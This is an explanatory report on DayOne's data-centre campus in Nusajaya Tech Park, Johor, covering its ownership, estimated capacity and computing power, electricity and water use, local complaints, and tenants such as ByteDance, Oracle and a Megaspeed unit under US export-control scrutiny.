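# The Nusajaya Tech Park Data Centres in Johor, Malaysia

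## The park and the growth of the DayOne campus

Nusajaya Tech Park is an industrial park in Iskandar Puteri, a city in the south of the Malaysian state of Johor, about 15 km from the Tuas checkpoint on the Singapore border. It covers 210 hectares and, according to the trade news site Data Center Dynamics, will offer 836,100 square metres of business space when complete. Its tenants in 2023 included industrial firms such as the British aerospace company GKN. The largest data-centre campus in the park belongs to DayOne, a Singapore-based company that began as the international arm of GDS Holdings, a large Chinese data-centre operator.

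Telekom Malaysia, the national telecoms company, and the American operator Equinix also have data centres in the park. Baxtel's *DayOne*, an entry in a commercial directory of data centres, lists two Telekom Malaysia buildings within 300 metres of DayOne's first building, and Equinix's JH1 a little further away. Equinix is building a second data centre, JH2, nearby and plans to open it in 2027. Several other large campuses in Iskandar Puteri are a mile or two away in separate industrial parks, so their capacity is not part of this park's total.

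### Why the demand came to Johor

Singapore is Southeast Asia's main data hub, but it imports water and power, and by 2019 data centres were using 7% of its electricity. That year the government stopped allowing new ones. Investors and operators turned to Malaysia, where land was cheap and energy plentiful (Chandler, 2025, *Malaysia aspires to provide the backbone of the global AI boom*).

Singapore lifted the ban in January 2022 but approved only selected operators, for small amounts of capacity. GDS's international arm was one of four operators that won capacity in 2023. The building it started there in 2025 has a capacity of about 20 megawatts (MW), according to *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026), a summary of DayOne's stock-market filing by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. That is less than a third of what the company had already announced for its first three buildings in Johor.

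The AI boom then increased demand for data centres in places where power and land are cheap. Training a large AI model is one long computation that takes days or weeks, so the servers do not have to be near users, as they do for a bank or a games company, where every millisecond of delay matters. Chandler cites an estimate by the market-data firm DC Byte that data-centre capacity in the whole of Johor rose from 10 MW to over 1,500 MW in the three years to 2024.

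### Megawatts, leases and chips

Operators size these buildings by IT power, the electricity available to the servers, measured in megawatts and excluding cooling and other losses. DayOne also sells by the megawatt. Under a wholesale lease, a customer rents space, power and cooling in bulk and installs its own servers, while DayOne maintains the building and guarantees a level of service. The contracts usually run 10 to 15 years on take-or-pay terms, so the customer owes the rent whether or not it uses the capacity. DayOne generally passes on the cost of electricity according to how much each customer uses.

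智东西 reports that in September 2026 DayOne had about 962 MW of capacity in service (ready for customers), 1,328 MW under construction and 2.3 gigawatts (2,300 MW) booked. Booked capacity is what customers have contracted for, whether or not it has been built. These figures cover all ten of DayOne's markets, from Japan to Spain, and don't show how much of this capacity is in Johor.

DayOne's customers supply the servers, so its capacity figures do not show how much computing takes place on the campus. Outsiders have to infer which chips are installed and then add up the different models in a common unit. This is usually the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. In *DayOne Nusajaya*, an estimate for this campus by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, one H100-equivalent works out at about 2 quadrillion 8-bit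 operations a second.

The United States requires licences to sell advanced AI chips to China and some other destinations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls. It also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive controlled US technology without a licence. The controls long treated renting chips differently from buying them. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could often use one abroad by remote access, meaning over a network and without owning or receiving it, until a US rule of November 2026 addressed the practice.

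### From GDS to DayOne

GDS entered Southeast Asia in July 2021 by buying its land in the park. In May 2022 it set up a company, later called GDS International, to hold its business outside mainland China, with headquarters in Singapore. For its first two years, the company was simply a subsidiary of GDS.

Outside investors reduced GDS's stake in GDS International in two funding rounds in 2024. The first raised about $587 million from funds including Hillhouse and Boyu Capital and left GDS with about 52.7%, according to Asia Tech Review's *DayOne*. The second, in December, raised $1.2 billion and cut its stake to 35.6%. GDS then stopped consolidating the unit in its accounts and lost the right to appoint most of the directors, according to Reuters' *Data centre operator DayOne aims to raise over 1 billion* (2025). The new investors included the American firms Coatue and Baupost, the American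 financier Ken Griffin and SoftBank's Vision Fund. GDS International became DayOne on 1 January 2025.

A third funding round closed in June 2026 at $4.5 billion, and DayOne (2026) announced that Coatue and Hillhouse, which led the round, had become its two largest shareholders. The new shares diluted GDS's holding, and GDS had also sold some of its shares in the first quarter. By November, when DayOne had filed to list on Nasdaq, GDS held about 19.4%, and Coatue and Hillhouse held about 19.5% each. 智东西 and 杨 (2026), in *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克*, report these holdings from the filing.

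Judged by shareholdings alone, DayOne is hard to call a Chinese subsidiary. No shareholder is close to a majority, and GDS's *Announcement of the Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) describes DayOne as an independent company in which GDS holds a minority interest. But GDS's stake is only 0.1 percentage points smaller than those of the two largest shareholders, and one of them, Hillhouse, is an investment firm that started in Beijing.

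DayOne has closer ties to GDS and China through its leadership and business than through its shareholders. William Huang, who founded GDS and remains its chairman and chief executive, is also DayOne's chairman, according to DayOne's *About us* page. DayOne has attributed part of its recent losses to the cost of ending a customer-support arrangement with GDS, which suggests that the two businesses were still separating well after the change of name. DayOne's main customer is ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The shared chairman probably matters most for control, because he heads both boards regardless of changes in shareholdings. DayOne began as a Chinese business and still has some Chinese leadership and customers, but it is no longer majority Chinese-owned.

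### The first three buildings

GDS originally planned to build 22,500 square metres of floor space with 54 MW of IT power, according to The Star's 2021 article *GDS Holdings to develop hyperscale data centre in Johor*. The company expected the first 18 MW to open in 2024. The Star's *GDS to invest RM1.38bil in hyperscale data centre* reported that GDS broke ground in April 2022, with the plan still at 54 MW and a budget of RM1.38 billion.

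The campus opened sixteen months later, ahead of that schedule. At the ceremony in August 2023, GDS announced 69.5 MW of IT power for phase 1 in three buildings, NTP1, NTP2 and NTP3, and said it had delivered NTP1 within 14 months. (The launch release that DayOne now publishes calls the company DayOne throughout.) The floor area was unchanged from the 2021 plan, but GDS had increased the power by 29%, which raised the density from 2.4 to about 3.1 kilowatts per square metre. According to Baxtel, one anchor customer took all three buildings.

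Phase 2 is several times larger than phase 1. Epoch AI counts ten buildings in it and dates the first land clearing to June 2023, before the opening ceremony for phase 1. The work has gone fast, partly because DayOne assembles its data centres from prefabricated modules. The company puts its usual delivery time at 8.5 to 12 months. Baxtel's *DayOne* entry for NTP-F, one of the later buildings, lists construction as starting in 2024 and the building as entering service in the second quarter of 2025.

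DayOne is also acquiring land and raising money to expand further. In June 2026 it conditionally agreed to buy 65 acres in Gerbang Nusajaya, the larger development around the tech park, from the Malaysian property group Paragon Globe for RM398 million, or about $96 million. Data Center Map's directory entry *DayOne Gerbang Nusajaya* lists the plot as land banked, so it adds no capacity to the campus for now. The plot is five times the size of the 13-acre lot that Baxtel lists for NTP1.

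In October seven banks lent DayOne RM15 billion for expansion in Johor, on top of the RM15 billion it had raised in 2025 (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*). That money is for Johor as a whole, where DayOne has a second campus at Kempas Tech Park, and the share that will go to Nusajaya is not public.

### What phase 2 may hold

The most detailed public estimate of the campus is Epoch AI's, which combines satellite and drone images, DayOne's own disclosures and a model of the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity a server uses turns into heat that must be removed, so the number and size of the cooling units visible from above give a rough idea of how much power the servers below can draw. Epoch AI then converts power into computing capacity based on which chips were available when a building opened and how much computing those chips deliver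 per watt.

Epoch AI leaves out the three buildings of phase 1 because reports described phase 2 as the region's first site able to run AI computing on a large scale. Its figures for phase 2 are cumulative. The last column below shows the computing added at each step divided by the power added.

| Date | Buildings operating | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per added MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
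| End of 2024 | 1–2 | 50 MW | 34,000 | 680 |
| January 2026 | 1–6 | 240 MW | 282,000 | about 1,305 |
| October 2026 (projected) | 1–10 | 473 MW | 584,000 | about 1,296 |

The evidence for the three rows varies in quality. The first relies on DayOne's own statement that it had 120 MW operating in Johor. Epoch AI assigns 50 MW of that to these two buildings, which is plausible because phase 1's 69.5 MW nearly matches the remaining 70 MW. The date is less certain because it comes from the earliest archived copy of the statement, and the buildings may have opened sooner. For January 2026, Epoch AI counted buildings 3 to 6 as operational because they looked complete.

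Epoch AI projected the last step in the campus's growth rather than observing it. In early April 2026, buildings 7 to 10 looked mostly finished, with some work still going on at the edges. Epoch AI allowed three months to complete them and three more to reach full capacity, which gives October. Its headline figures of 473 MW and 584,000 H100-equivalents are therefore what the campus should contain if construction and fitting-out kept to that schedule. Nearly half of the power and just over half of the computing depend on that schedule.

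The chips are a bigger uncertainty. Epoch AI infers that the campus uses Nvidia H100s and B300s, which are newer and more efficient, and it lists the chips' owner as unknown. The total depends heavily on that inference, because a megawatt supports 680 H100-equivalents in the first two buildings and about 1,300 in the later ones (last column of the table). If every building matched the first two, the same 473 MW would support about 322,000 H100-equivalents (473 × 680), 45% below the published total. The figure would be lower still if some halls held ordinary servers of the kind ByteDance needs for video and online shopping.

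Epoch AI also estimates the capital cost of phase 2 at $17.9 billion. The cost is about $38 million per megawatt at every step, so it appears to be a multiple of the power estimate rather than an independent check on it. In 2022, GDS budgeted RM1.38 billion for 54 MW, or roughly $6 million per megawatt. Most of the $17.9 billion is presumably for servers, which customers would pay for under a wholesale lease.

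### How the estimate fits DayOne's own figures

DayOne's *Johor, Malaysia Data Center* lists 390 MW of capacity in service at Nusajaya and Kempas combined, a figure that Epoch AI dates to 30 January 2026. Epoch AI estimated phase 2 at 240 MW that month. Adding the 69.5 MW of phase 1 gives about 310 MW at Nusajaya and leaves about 80 MW for Kempas. This split is consistent with Epoch AI's view that Nusajaya had by far the larger share, but it is mild support at best, because Epoch AI already had the 390 MW figure when it made the estimate.

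A company-wide figure gives a looser check. DayOne's results for 2025 list 454 MW "brought into service" across all its markets. This could mean the year's additions or the total to date, but either is consistent with 390 MW in Johor.

The October projection is harder to reconcile with what DayOne has published. With phase 1 included, it implies about 542 MW at Nusajaya alone. DayOne also describes its Johor sites as having "over 478 MW" of operational capacity, but this figure is undated and again covers both campuses. The Star's *Malaysia to be focus of DayOne's plans* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Jimmy Yan, general manager of DayOne's Malaysian company, gave a target of up to 500 MW for the two combined.

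DayOne may have expanded its plan for the campus. Phase 1 also outgrew its plan, and a company that doubles its bank financing in Johor is unlikely to be keeping to an old target. The 542 MW projected for Nusajaya would also fit within the 962 MW that DayOne had in service worldwide in September 2026. But the projection may equally be too early, because a building can look finished, with all its cooling in place, some time before DayOne counts it as in service. The figure of about 310 MW in January 2026 is better supported. The 542 MW for October is plausible, but no newer image or DayOne figure for Nusajaya alone has yet confirmed it.

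Sources also disagree on the number of buildings. Baxtel counts 16 on five plots. Epoch AI counts ten, which brings the total to 13 with the three in phase 1. DayOne's list of buildings with environmental certificates goes up to NTP12, but it skips several numbers and may not include every building. The counts could differ because one source includes unfinished buildings, or because one treats two connected halls as a single building. None of the sources breaks down capacity by building, so choosing 13 or 16 does not change the megawatt totals, but the disagreement makes it risky to estimate the size of the campus from that of a typical building.

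## Electricity and water for the park

Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), Malaysia's national electricity utility, supplies DayOne's campus from the public grid. TNB and GDS signed their first supply agreement in October 2022, six months after GDS broke ground, and added a supplement in March 2023. TNB (2023) planned to start the campus on an interim supply of 16 MW in July 2023 and raise this to a permanent 85.5 MW by the end of the year.

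Both figures are limits on the whole site's demand, so they cover cooling and other losses as well as the servers. Phase 1's three buildings have 69.5 MW of IT power, so the permanent supply allows 23% more than the servers can draw. At the same ratio, the interim supply could have run about 13 MW of servers, less than a fifth of phase 1.

Phase 2 needs a much larger connection. Epoch AI projected 473 MW of IT power for October 2026, more than five times the 2023 supply even before cooling. DayOne must have contracted for far more power since 2023. In a June 2026 company release, its chief executive, Jamie Khoo, described DayOne as "TNB's largest customer".

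### From the grid to the server hall

Large data centres in Johor can connect directly to the 275-kilovolt (kV) transmission network. A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, which reduces losses along the line. The line ends at a landing station on the customer's site. Transformers then lower the voltage in stages, typically to 33 or 11 kV and finally to the few hundred volts that server equipment uses.

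Two contracts give an idea of the cost and time involved, although neither names the data centre. The Star's *MN Holdings bags RM136mil substation engineering contract* (2024) reports a contract for a new 275 kV landing station at a Johor data centre, including moving the smaller existing 33/11 kV station. The Star's *Jati Tinggi wins RM161mil data centre contract* (2025) reports that TNB's contractor has 540 days to build a 275 kV connection. That is about 18 months, while DayOne usually delivers a building in 8.5 to 12 months. A similar gap may be why TNB started phase 1 on a temporary supply.

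In a data centre, batteries normally power the servers for the first moments of a power cut, and standby generators, usually diesel, take over if it lasts. DayOne reports 99.9972% uptime for 2025 across all its operating sites, equal to about 15 minutes of interruption a year. It does not give a separate figure for Nusajaya.

Other campuses nearby are adding to the demand on the grid. In January 2026 TM Nxera, a joint venture between Telekom Malaysia and a unit of Singapore's Singtel, secured 280 MW for its own campus in Iskandar Puteri, according to The Star's *TM Nxera partners with TNB to secure 280MW for data centre campus* (2026). Mustaffa (2026), in *Johor’s data centre boom brings pylons, noise and property worries*, cites 1,110 MW of live data-centre capacity across Johor. Natazha Harris, who heads the state agency Invest Johor, told Mustaffa that TNB and the water company Ranhill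 SAJ had to bring forward upgrades they had planned for 2030 or 2035.

### How much electricity the campus could use

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its IT equipment uses. The ideal is 1.0, which would mean all the electricity went to IT equipment. DayOne's PUE across its portfolio was 1.33 in 2025, so cooling and other overheads used 0.33 kilowatt-hours (kWh) for every kWh used by IT equipment. Johor makes up much of that portfolio, so the PUE at Nusajaya is probably similar.

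It is also within the range that regulators usually set. Asia Clean Energy Forum's *Benchmarks and standards for sustainable DCs* (2026) compares national data centre rules and finds that PUE limits are increasingly mandatory and average between 1.2 and 1.4.

At full load, phase 2's servers would use 473 MW for all 8,760 hours of the year, or about 4.1 terawatt-hours (TWh). Multiplying by 1.33 gives 5.5 TWh for the campus, or a constant demand of about 629 MW. The table repeats the calculation for the 240 MW that Epoch AI estimated for January 2026, and for 473 MW at an average load of 60%, a figure chosen for illustration.

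| Phase 2 IT power | Average load | Server electricity per year | Total per year at a PUE of 1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 MW (January 2026, estimated) | 100% | 2.1 TWh | 2.8 TWh |
| 473 MW (October 2026, projected) | 100% | 4.1 TWh | 5.5 TWh |
| 473 MW (October 2026, projected) | 60% | 2.5 TWh | 3.3 TWh |

Actual use is lower than the full-load figures. Customers take months to fill a new building with servers, and some of phase 2 may not have opened on schedule. Operators also size the supply for the highest load they expect, while servers draw less when they are idle or waiting for data. But total use falls slightly more slowly than the servers' use, because pumps, fans and transformers consume some electricity even in a half-empty hall.

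Malaysia's central bank has compared the electricity use of a 50 MW data centre to that of 22,000 households, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). At full load, that would be about 55 kWh per household per day, which is implausibly high for a home. The bank may have assumed a data centre running well below capacity, so scaling its comparison up to this campus would be unreliable.

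### Who pays for it

DayOne generally passes its electricity costs on to its tenants, so they would bear most of any rise in TNB's tariff for data centres. At 5.5 TWh a year, each extra sen (a hundredth of a ringgit) per kWh would add RM55 million to the campus's annual bill.

Large users typically pay both for the energy they consume and for the maximum demand they place on the grid, so a tenant with idle servers saves on energy but not necessarily on the demand charge. Efficiency also matters to tenants whose bills include a share of the cooling. Cutting the PUE from 1.33 to the 1.23 implied by phase 1's supply contract would save about 0.4 TWh a year at full load.

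### Renewable electricity

DayOne has signed three large contracts for solar power in Malaysia, but only the smallest is specifically for Nusajaya. *GDS signs long term vPPA in Malaysia* (Oladimeji, 2024) reports that GDS agreed in February 2024 to a 21-year "virtual" purchase from the Malaysian firm Cenergi, covering 22.5 MW of solar capacity for this campus. In a virtual purchase, the solar farm sells its electricity to the grid, while the buyer agrees a price and typically receives certificates for the renewable power. Even at full output day and night, 22.5 MW of solar capacity would produce only 0.2 TWh a year, under 4% of the campus's use at full load.

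The later contracts use Malaysia's Corporate Renewable Energy Supply Scheme (CRESS), which lets large companies buy clean power through TNB's grid, according to Power Technology. In June 2025, DayOne secured up to 500 MW over 21 years from new solar farms that a TNB subsidiary will build and run. A year later it signed for about 1.5 gigawatts of solar panels, measured at peak output, and 2.2 gigawatt-hours of batteries. Some of those panels will float on hydroelectric reservoirs. Both deals cover DayOne's operations across Malaysia, including Kempas. (The June 2026 release names Lim Ah Doo as DayOne's chairman, while the company's *About us* page names William Huang.)

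Solar farms produce nothing at night and little under heavy cloud, so their average output is well below their peak capacity. If the panels in the 2026 contract averaged 15% of their peak output, they would generate about 2 TWh a year, a little over a third of what phase 2 alone would use at full load. The batteries could run phase 2 for about three and a half hours, enough for an evening but not a whole night.

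DayOne aims to match all its electricity use with renewable energy by 2030. It also plans to cut emissions from its own operations and purchased electricity by 42% from their 2025 level. That target is demanding because the company has more capacity under construction than in service, and meeting it depends on the solar farms opening on time. In 2025 DayOne bought about 180 gigawatt-hours of renewable electricity through green tariffs across its portfolio, enough to supply a constant load of only about 21 MW.

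These purchases can pay for new solar farms, but they do not give the campus a separate supply. At night its servers still run on grid power, which in Malaysia comes largely from gas and coal. DayOne's Jimmy Yan said in The Sun's *DayOne Data Centers prioritises efficient use of power and water* that solar replaces "brown energy" but does not reduce consumption.

### How much water the campus could use

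Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres of water a data centre uses per kWh of IT electricity. At full load, 473 MW of servers use about 11.4 million kWh a day, so a WUE of 1 would mean about 11 million litres a day. The benchmark table from the Asia Clean Energy Forum has a ceiling of 2.2, apparently for Malaysia. That would allow about 25 million litres a day.

In July 2025, Yan gave a figure of "a few million litres of water per day" for DayOne itself. He did not specify which sites this covered. A photo caption in The Sun's *DayOne prioritises efficient usage of energy and water* (2025) places the interview at the Nusajaya campus, but he may have meant all of DayOne's Malaysian operations.

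His answer still allows a rough estimate, if "a few million" meant three million litres a day across both Johor campuses. DayOne had 120 MW operating in Johor around the end of 2024 and 390 MW by January 2026, so its capacity in July 2025 was probably between the two. At full load, three million litres a day would then mean a WUE of between 0.3 and 1.0 litres per kilowatt-hour. At those rates, the 473 MW of phase 2 would use roughly 4 to 12 million litres a day. If the servers were only partly loaded in July 2025, the true WUE was higher.

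Most of the variation comes from the cooling design. An evaporative system removes heat by turning some of its water to vapour, about 1.5 litres for each kWh of heat. Operators must also drain and replace some of the water before minerals build up in it. A site that relied entirely on evaporation would therefore have a WUE well above 1.

The alternative is to circulate the same water in a closed loop and release the heat to the air through fans and chillers. This uses very little water but more electricity, so WUE falls while PUE rises. Yan said several of DayOne's facilities use this "zero water" cooling and that the company tries to balance water and electricity use. A mix of designs would fit the low range estimated above, but he did not say which system each Nusajaya building uses.

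### Replacing drinking water

Ranhill SAJ supplies Johor's mains water. Data centres can use less of it by cooling with treated wastewater or river water, and some in the state already do. The Chinese operator ZDATA told Reuters that its Johor data centre uses only treated wastewater, according to AsiaOne.

DayOne's best-documented alternative water supply is at Kempas, its other Johor campus, where it has built a plant to treat raw water from the Tebrau river under an agreement with the Johor State Water Company. DayOne's *Empowering Green Data Ecosystems with Alternative Water Sources* describes this as Malaysia's only river-water treatment system dedicated to data centres. The plant may free up drinking water for other users in Johor, but neither it nor ZDATA's use of wastewater shows that Nusajaya has switched to another source.

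### What Johor requires of new projects

Johor has vetted data-centre projects more strictly since 2024. Developers must now show where their electricity will come from, and renewable energy is increasingly a condition of approval. In late 2025 the state banned the two most water-intensive categories of data centre, which can need up to 50 million litres a day.

At full load and a WUE of 2.2, phase 2 would use half of the 50 million litres that marks the top of the banned range, and less on the estimate from Yan's figure. This does not show that a new campus of the same size would pass, because the ban also covers amounts below 50 million litres. The rules apply to new projects, so they would presumably cover the 65 acres that DayOne has agreed to buy in Gerbang Nusajaya, where the source of power and water could limit how much it builds.

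Cheam Tat Inn, who runs the Malaysian business of Equinix, another operator in the park, said discussions two years earlier had been only about building capacity, but were now about how a company would use power and whether it was considering renewables.

### Complaints from residents

The best-documented complaints of 2026 in Iskandar Puteri are about other companies' projects or about sites with no established link to DayOne. At Eco Botanic, an upscale housing estate, they are about a 64 MW data centre that TM Nxera is building and the new power lines nearby. Lee Shi Qing, a finance manager, told Mustaffa that she had put her new terraced house up for sale partly because of the high-voltage lines. She had bought it for about RM1 million and had received only two enquiries.

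The data centre and pylons may not be the main reason for the lack of buyers. Lee herself said the market was saturated, and Johor had 4,222 completed homes and 9,946 serviced apartments unsold in the first half of 2026, the most of any Malaysian state. But Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor Bahru, argued that pylons can put off many buyers even if the lines are harmless, because "perception heavily dictates pricing". Scientific evidence does not establish a health risk from the lines at the distances discussed.

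The Straits Times used map data and satellite images to count more than 200 transmission towers around Iskandar Puteri, about a fifth of which appeared to have been built since late 2025. It could not tell which towers served data centres. TNB did not answer the newspaper's questions, and TM Nxera declined to comment.

In a second dispute, residents of the townships of Nusantara Prima and Nusa Bayu objected to a data-centre development near Persiaran Bayu, a road in Iskandar Puteri, and complained of dust, humming and heat, according to AsiaOne's *Johor's data centre surge unsettles Iskandar Puteri residents, some consider selling homes* (2026). This appears to be the dispute that led in February to Malaysia's first protests against a data centre, over pollution and water. The project's location alone does not show that it is linked to DayOne or Nusajaya Tech Park.

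Operators elsewhere in Johor have responded to concerns about resources mainly by describing their technology. Besides ZDATA's wastewater supply, Japan's NTT has promised closed-circuit cooling, and Bridge Data Centres says solar provides more than half of its power in the state. These measures address water and electricity use, but not dust, noise or the view from people's homes.

In November 2026 Johor's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, responded to concerns about data centres' effect on water and electricity supplies by saying the state government would not sacrifice residents' welfare to attract investment, according to Berita Harian's *Kesejahteraan penduduk Johor tidak dikorbankan demi pelaburan* (2026). The ban on the designs that use the most water helps keep that promise for new projects. For residents who already live beside a data centre, the distance between buildings and homes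 matters more, and neither the ban nor the power-sourcing rule changes it.

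## Who rents the space: ByteDance, Oracle and Speedmatrix

DayOne (2026) announced on 5 October that it had filed publicly for a US stock-market listing. The filing is a Form F-1, the registration statement that foreign companies submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. According to the main figures, published by Chinese financial outlets, DayOne earns most of its money in Malaysia and from a single customer, which the filing describes but does not name.

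### DayOne's finances

DayOne's revenue rose from $178 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, then reached $512 million in the first half of 2026 alone. *字节御用数据中心，要IPO了* (李, 2026) reports that Malaysia supplied 81.5% of revenue in 2025 and 87.0% in the first half of 2026. The growth came from opening new buildings. *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* (郑, 2026) reports that the capacity DayOne billed customers for, across all its markets, rose from 213 MW in June 2025 to 666 MW a year later.

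The company made a net loss of about $367 million in 2025, but $342 million of its costs that year were payments to staff in shares, which use no cash. It lost another $77.2 million in the first half of 2026. Its adjusted EBITDA margin (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs, as a share of revenue) rose over the year from 32.3% to 40.2%, according to 金融界's *DayOne拟登陆纳斯达克最高募资50亿美元* (2026).

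In the first half of 2026, DayOne spent $3.11 billion on equipment, land rights and advance payments for construction, about six times its revenue. Its operations generated $14 million in cash, so investors and banks funded almost all of the spending.

At the end of June DayOne had $12.84 billion of assets, $6.50 billion of liabilities and $6.36 billion of convertible preferred shares, which it had sold in its funding rounds. The liabilities and preferred shares together slightly exceed the assets, so the balance sheet shows nothing left for ordinary shareholders. 郑 explains that if DayOne has not listed by the end of 2030, a sufficient majority of the preferred shareholders can require it to start a formal process to cash them out.

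### What the landlord can see

DayOne's take-or-pay leases protect it from swings in demand for computing, as long as the tenant stays solvent. Press accounts of the filing do not explain what happens if a change in the law stops a tenant from using its chips.

A lease of 10 to 15 years may also cover two or three generations of hardware, because companies often replace AI servers after about five years. A tenant could replace ordinary servers with AI chips, or the reverse, without renting more megawatts.

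DayOne must measure each tenant's electricity use to pass on the cost, so it knows how much power a tenant draws and when. It can probably also tell AI servers from ordinary ones, because a rack of ordinary servers typically draws around 10 kilowatts, while a rack of Nvidia's recent AI systems can draw more than 100 and needs liquid cooling.

DayOne may see more in some halls. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company uses its own software to manage racks of graphics cards, the type of chip used for most AI work, and to track system health and hardware use. The article does not make clear whether this covers tenants' servers.

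DayOne could not normally learn from any of this which programs are running or whose data they are processing. A power meter might show that a hall has run near full load for a month, which would be consistent with training an AI model, but it would not show who ordered the work. If the tenant is a neocloud, a company that sells time on its chips, the users are the tenant's customers and may have no contract with DayOne. To identify them, DayOne would need to get the tenant's records or include a right to inspect them in the lease.

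### ByteDance

The F-1 describes DayOne's largest customer as a technology company with a leading global short-video platform. This customer accounted for 69.4% of revenue in 2025 and 69.2% in the first half of 2026. 智东西 reports that the US news outlet The Information, citing people familiar with the matter, identified the customer as ByteDance.

DayOne's business in Finland supports the identification. It has developed two sites there, in Kouvola and Lahti, with a combined 281 MW, and both are fully booked, according to the filing. 李 points out that TikTok has announced data centres in the same two towns as part of its response to European data rules.

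By September 2026 ByteDance had committed to rent 838 MW from DayOne in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland. If it has taken all 281 MW in Finland, that leaves at most 557 MW for Malaysia and Thailand combined. The 838 MW is about 36% of the 2.3 gigawatts that customers have booked from DayOne worldwide, well below ByteDance's share of revenue, so DayOne should become less dependent on ByteDance as buildings for other customers open. The Information reported that ByteDance's share of contracted commitments falls below half in 2027. That would still be high compared with GDS, whose largest customer supplied about 30% of its revenue from 2023 to 2025.

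None of these reports places ByteDance in Nusajaya Tech Park, but DayOne's revenue figures make it very likely that ByteDance rents there. ByteDance accounted for 69.2% of DayOne's revenue in the first half of 2026, and only 13.0% of revenue came from outside Malaysia. Even if ByteDance paid all of that 13.0%, its payments in Malaysia made up at least 56.2% of total revenue, or about 65% of what DayOne earned in the country.

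This money probably came from the two Johor campuses, Nusajaya and Kempas, because DayOne's purchase of land near Kuala Lumpur was still conditional in August, according to The Star's *DayOne's next move in focus* (2026). In January, Nusajaya had an estimated 310 MW of the 390 MW in service at the two campuses. If ByteDance rented nothing at Nusajaya, Kempas would have had to earn about two-thirds of DayOne's Malaysian revenue with roughly a fifth of the capacity. Kempas may have grown since January, but probably not enough to make that plausible.

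The figures do not show which buildings ByteDance uses. It would be an obvious candidate for the unnamed anchor customer that took all three phase 1 buildings, because it had been a GDS customer since 2020 and TikTok's shopping business in Southeast Asia was growing fast when GDS broke ground.

### Video and shopping, or AI?

The Information reported that ByteDance uses the 838 MW to provide video services and process online shopping transactions. Epoch AI's estimate of 584,000 H100-equivalents for phase 2 assumes that its buildings are full of Nvidia AI chips. If ByteDance rents a large part of phase 2, the two descriptions are unlikely to both be entirely correct.

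US export controls make The Information's account more likely. Since October 2023 they have required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, even for delivery to a subsidiary in another country. ByteDance would have needed a licence to buy H100s for a hall it leased in Johor, but it could buy ordinary servers without one. The usual legal way to use advanced Nvidia chips was to rent them from a company allowed to own them.

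Dina (2026), in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance rents 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Norway from the neocloud Nscale. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server, they would use less than 5 MW. The deal shows that ByteDance uses AI chips abroad, but it is far too small to suggest what fills most of the 838 MW.

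The reported use does not rule out AI chips either. Choosing which video to show next, screening uploads and ranking products all rely on machine-learning models, which companies often run on graphics chips. A neocloud could also install its own chips in space ByteDance had leased. The Information's description covers sites in three countries, so the mix in Johor could differ from that in Finland.

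ByteDance uses enormous amounts of computing of every kind, so the size of its commitment does not settle the question. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to 鞭牛士's *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (2026). That is nearly 5 gigawatts, almost six times what it has booked from DayOne.

Satellite images of cooling equipment reveal little about whether a building holds AI chips or ordinary servers, since a megawatt of either gives off the same amount of heat. At Epoch AI's rate of about 1,300 H100-equivalents per megawatt in the newer buildings, every 100 MW of ordinary servers would lower the estimate of total computing power by about 130,000 H100-equivalents. If ordinary servers filled half of phase 2, the total would be about 292,000.

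Much of ByteDance's space most likely holds ordinary servers, with AI chips concentrated in halls that other companies rent or equip. If so, 584,000 is closer to what phase 2 could hold than to what it actually holds.

### Oracle

DayOne's second-largest customer supplied 12.3% of revenue in 2025 and 15.1% in the first half of 2026. Media reports identify it as Oracle, the American software and cloud company, which announced a partnership with DayOne in 2025, according to 李.

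The reports do not give the location of Oracle's space. If Oracle is the second-largest customer, at least some of its space must be in Malaysia, because that customer's 15.1% of revenue is more than the 13.0% DayOne earned outside Malaysia. The Malaysian space would be in Johor, at Nusajaya, Kempas or both. Oracle's share, unlike ByteDance's, is small enough to fit entirely within Kempas.

Oracle's customers there are also unknown. Oracle rents out computing, so they could be ordinary businesses in Southeast Asia or companies developing AI. As an American company, Oracle can own advanced Nvidia chips without the restrictions Chinese buyers face, so its halls are a more likely place for them than ByteDance's.

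ByteDance could also be one of Oracle's users in Johor. Oracle's data centres in Texas host TikTok, according to 鞭牛士, but this does not show that the two companies have a similar arrangement in Johor. If they did, ByteDance could account for as much as 84% of DayOne's revenue, directly and through Oracle.

### Speedmatrix and the case against Megaspeed

Speedmatrix is a much smaller tenant, with 18 MW. It belongs to Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud founded in 2023 as a spin-off from the Chinese games company 7Road. Thairath, a Thai news outlet, cites Malaysian and Indonesian customs data showing that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia chips, around 136,000 units, in its first few years. More than half were from the Blackwell series, which the United States did not allow Nvidia to sell to China.

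Renting these chips to Chinese customers was legal at the time, provided the chips stayed outside China. Megaspeed is alleged to have diverted some of them into China, which would break US export controls. The US government opened an investigation. ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's story on the case, includes no reply from Megaspeed.

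Bridge Data Centres, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, was the first landlord known to act. In February 2026 it told lenders that Megaspeed would no longer occupy its Malaysian campus and moved the 68.4 MW to another cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Bridge had recently arranged a $2.8 billion credit line. American banks that had lent to the Malaysian facility then tightened the wording of their loan documents to limit their exposure to breaches of US law.

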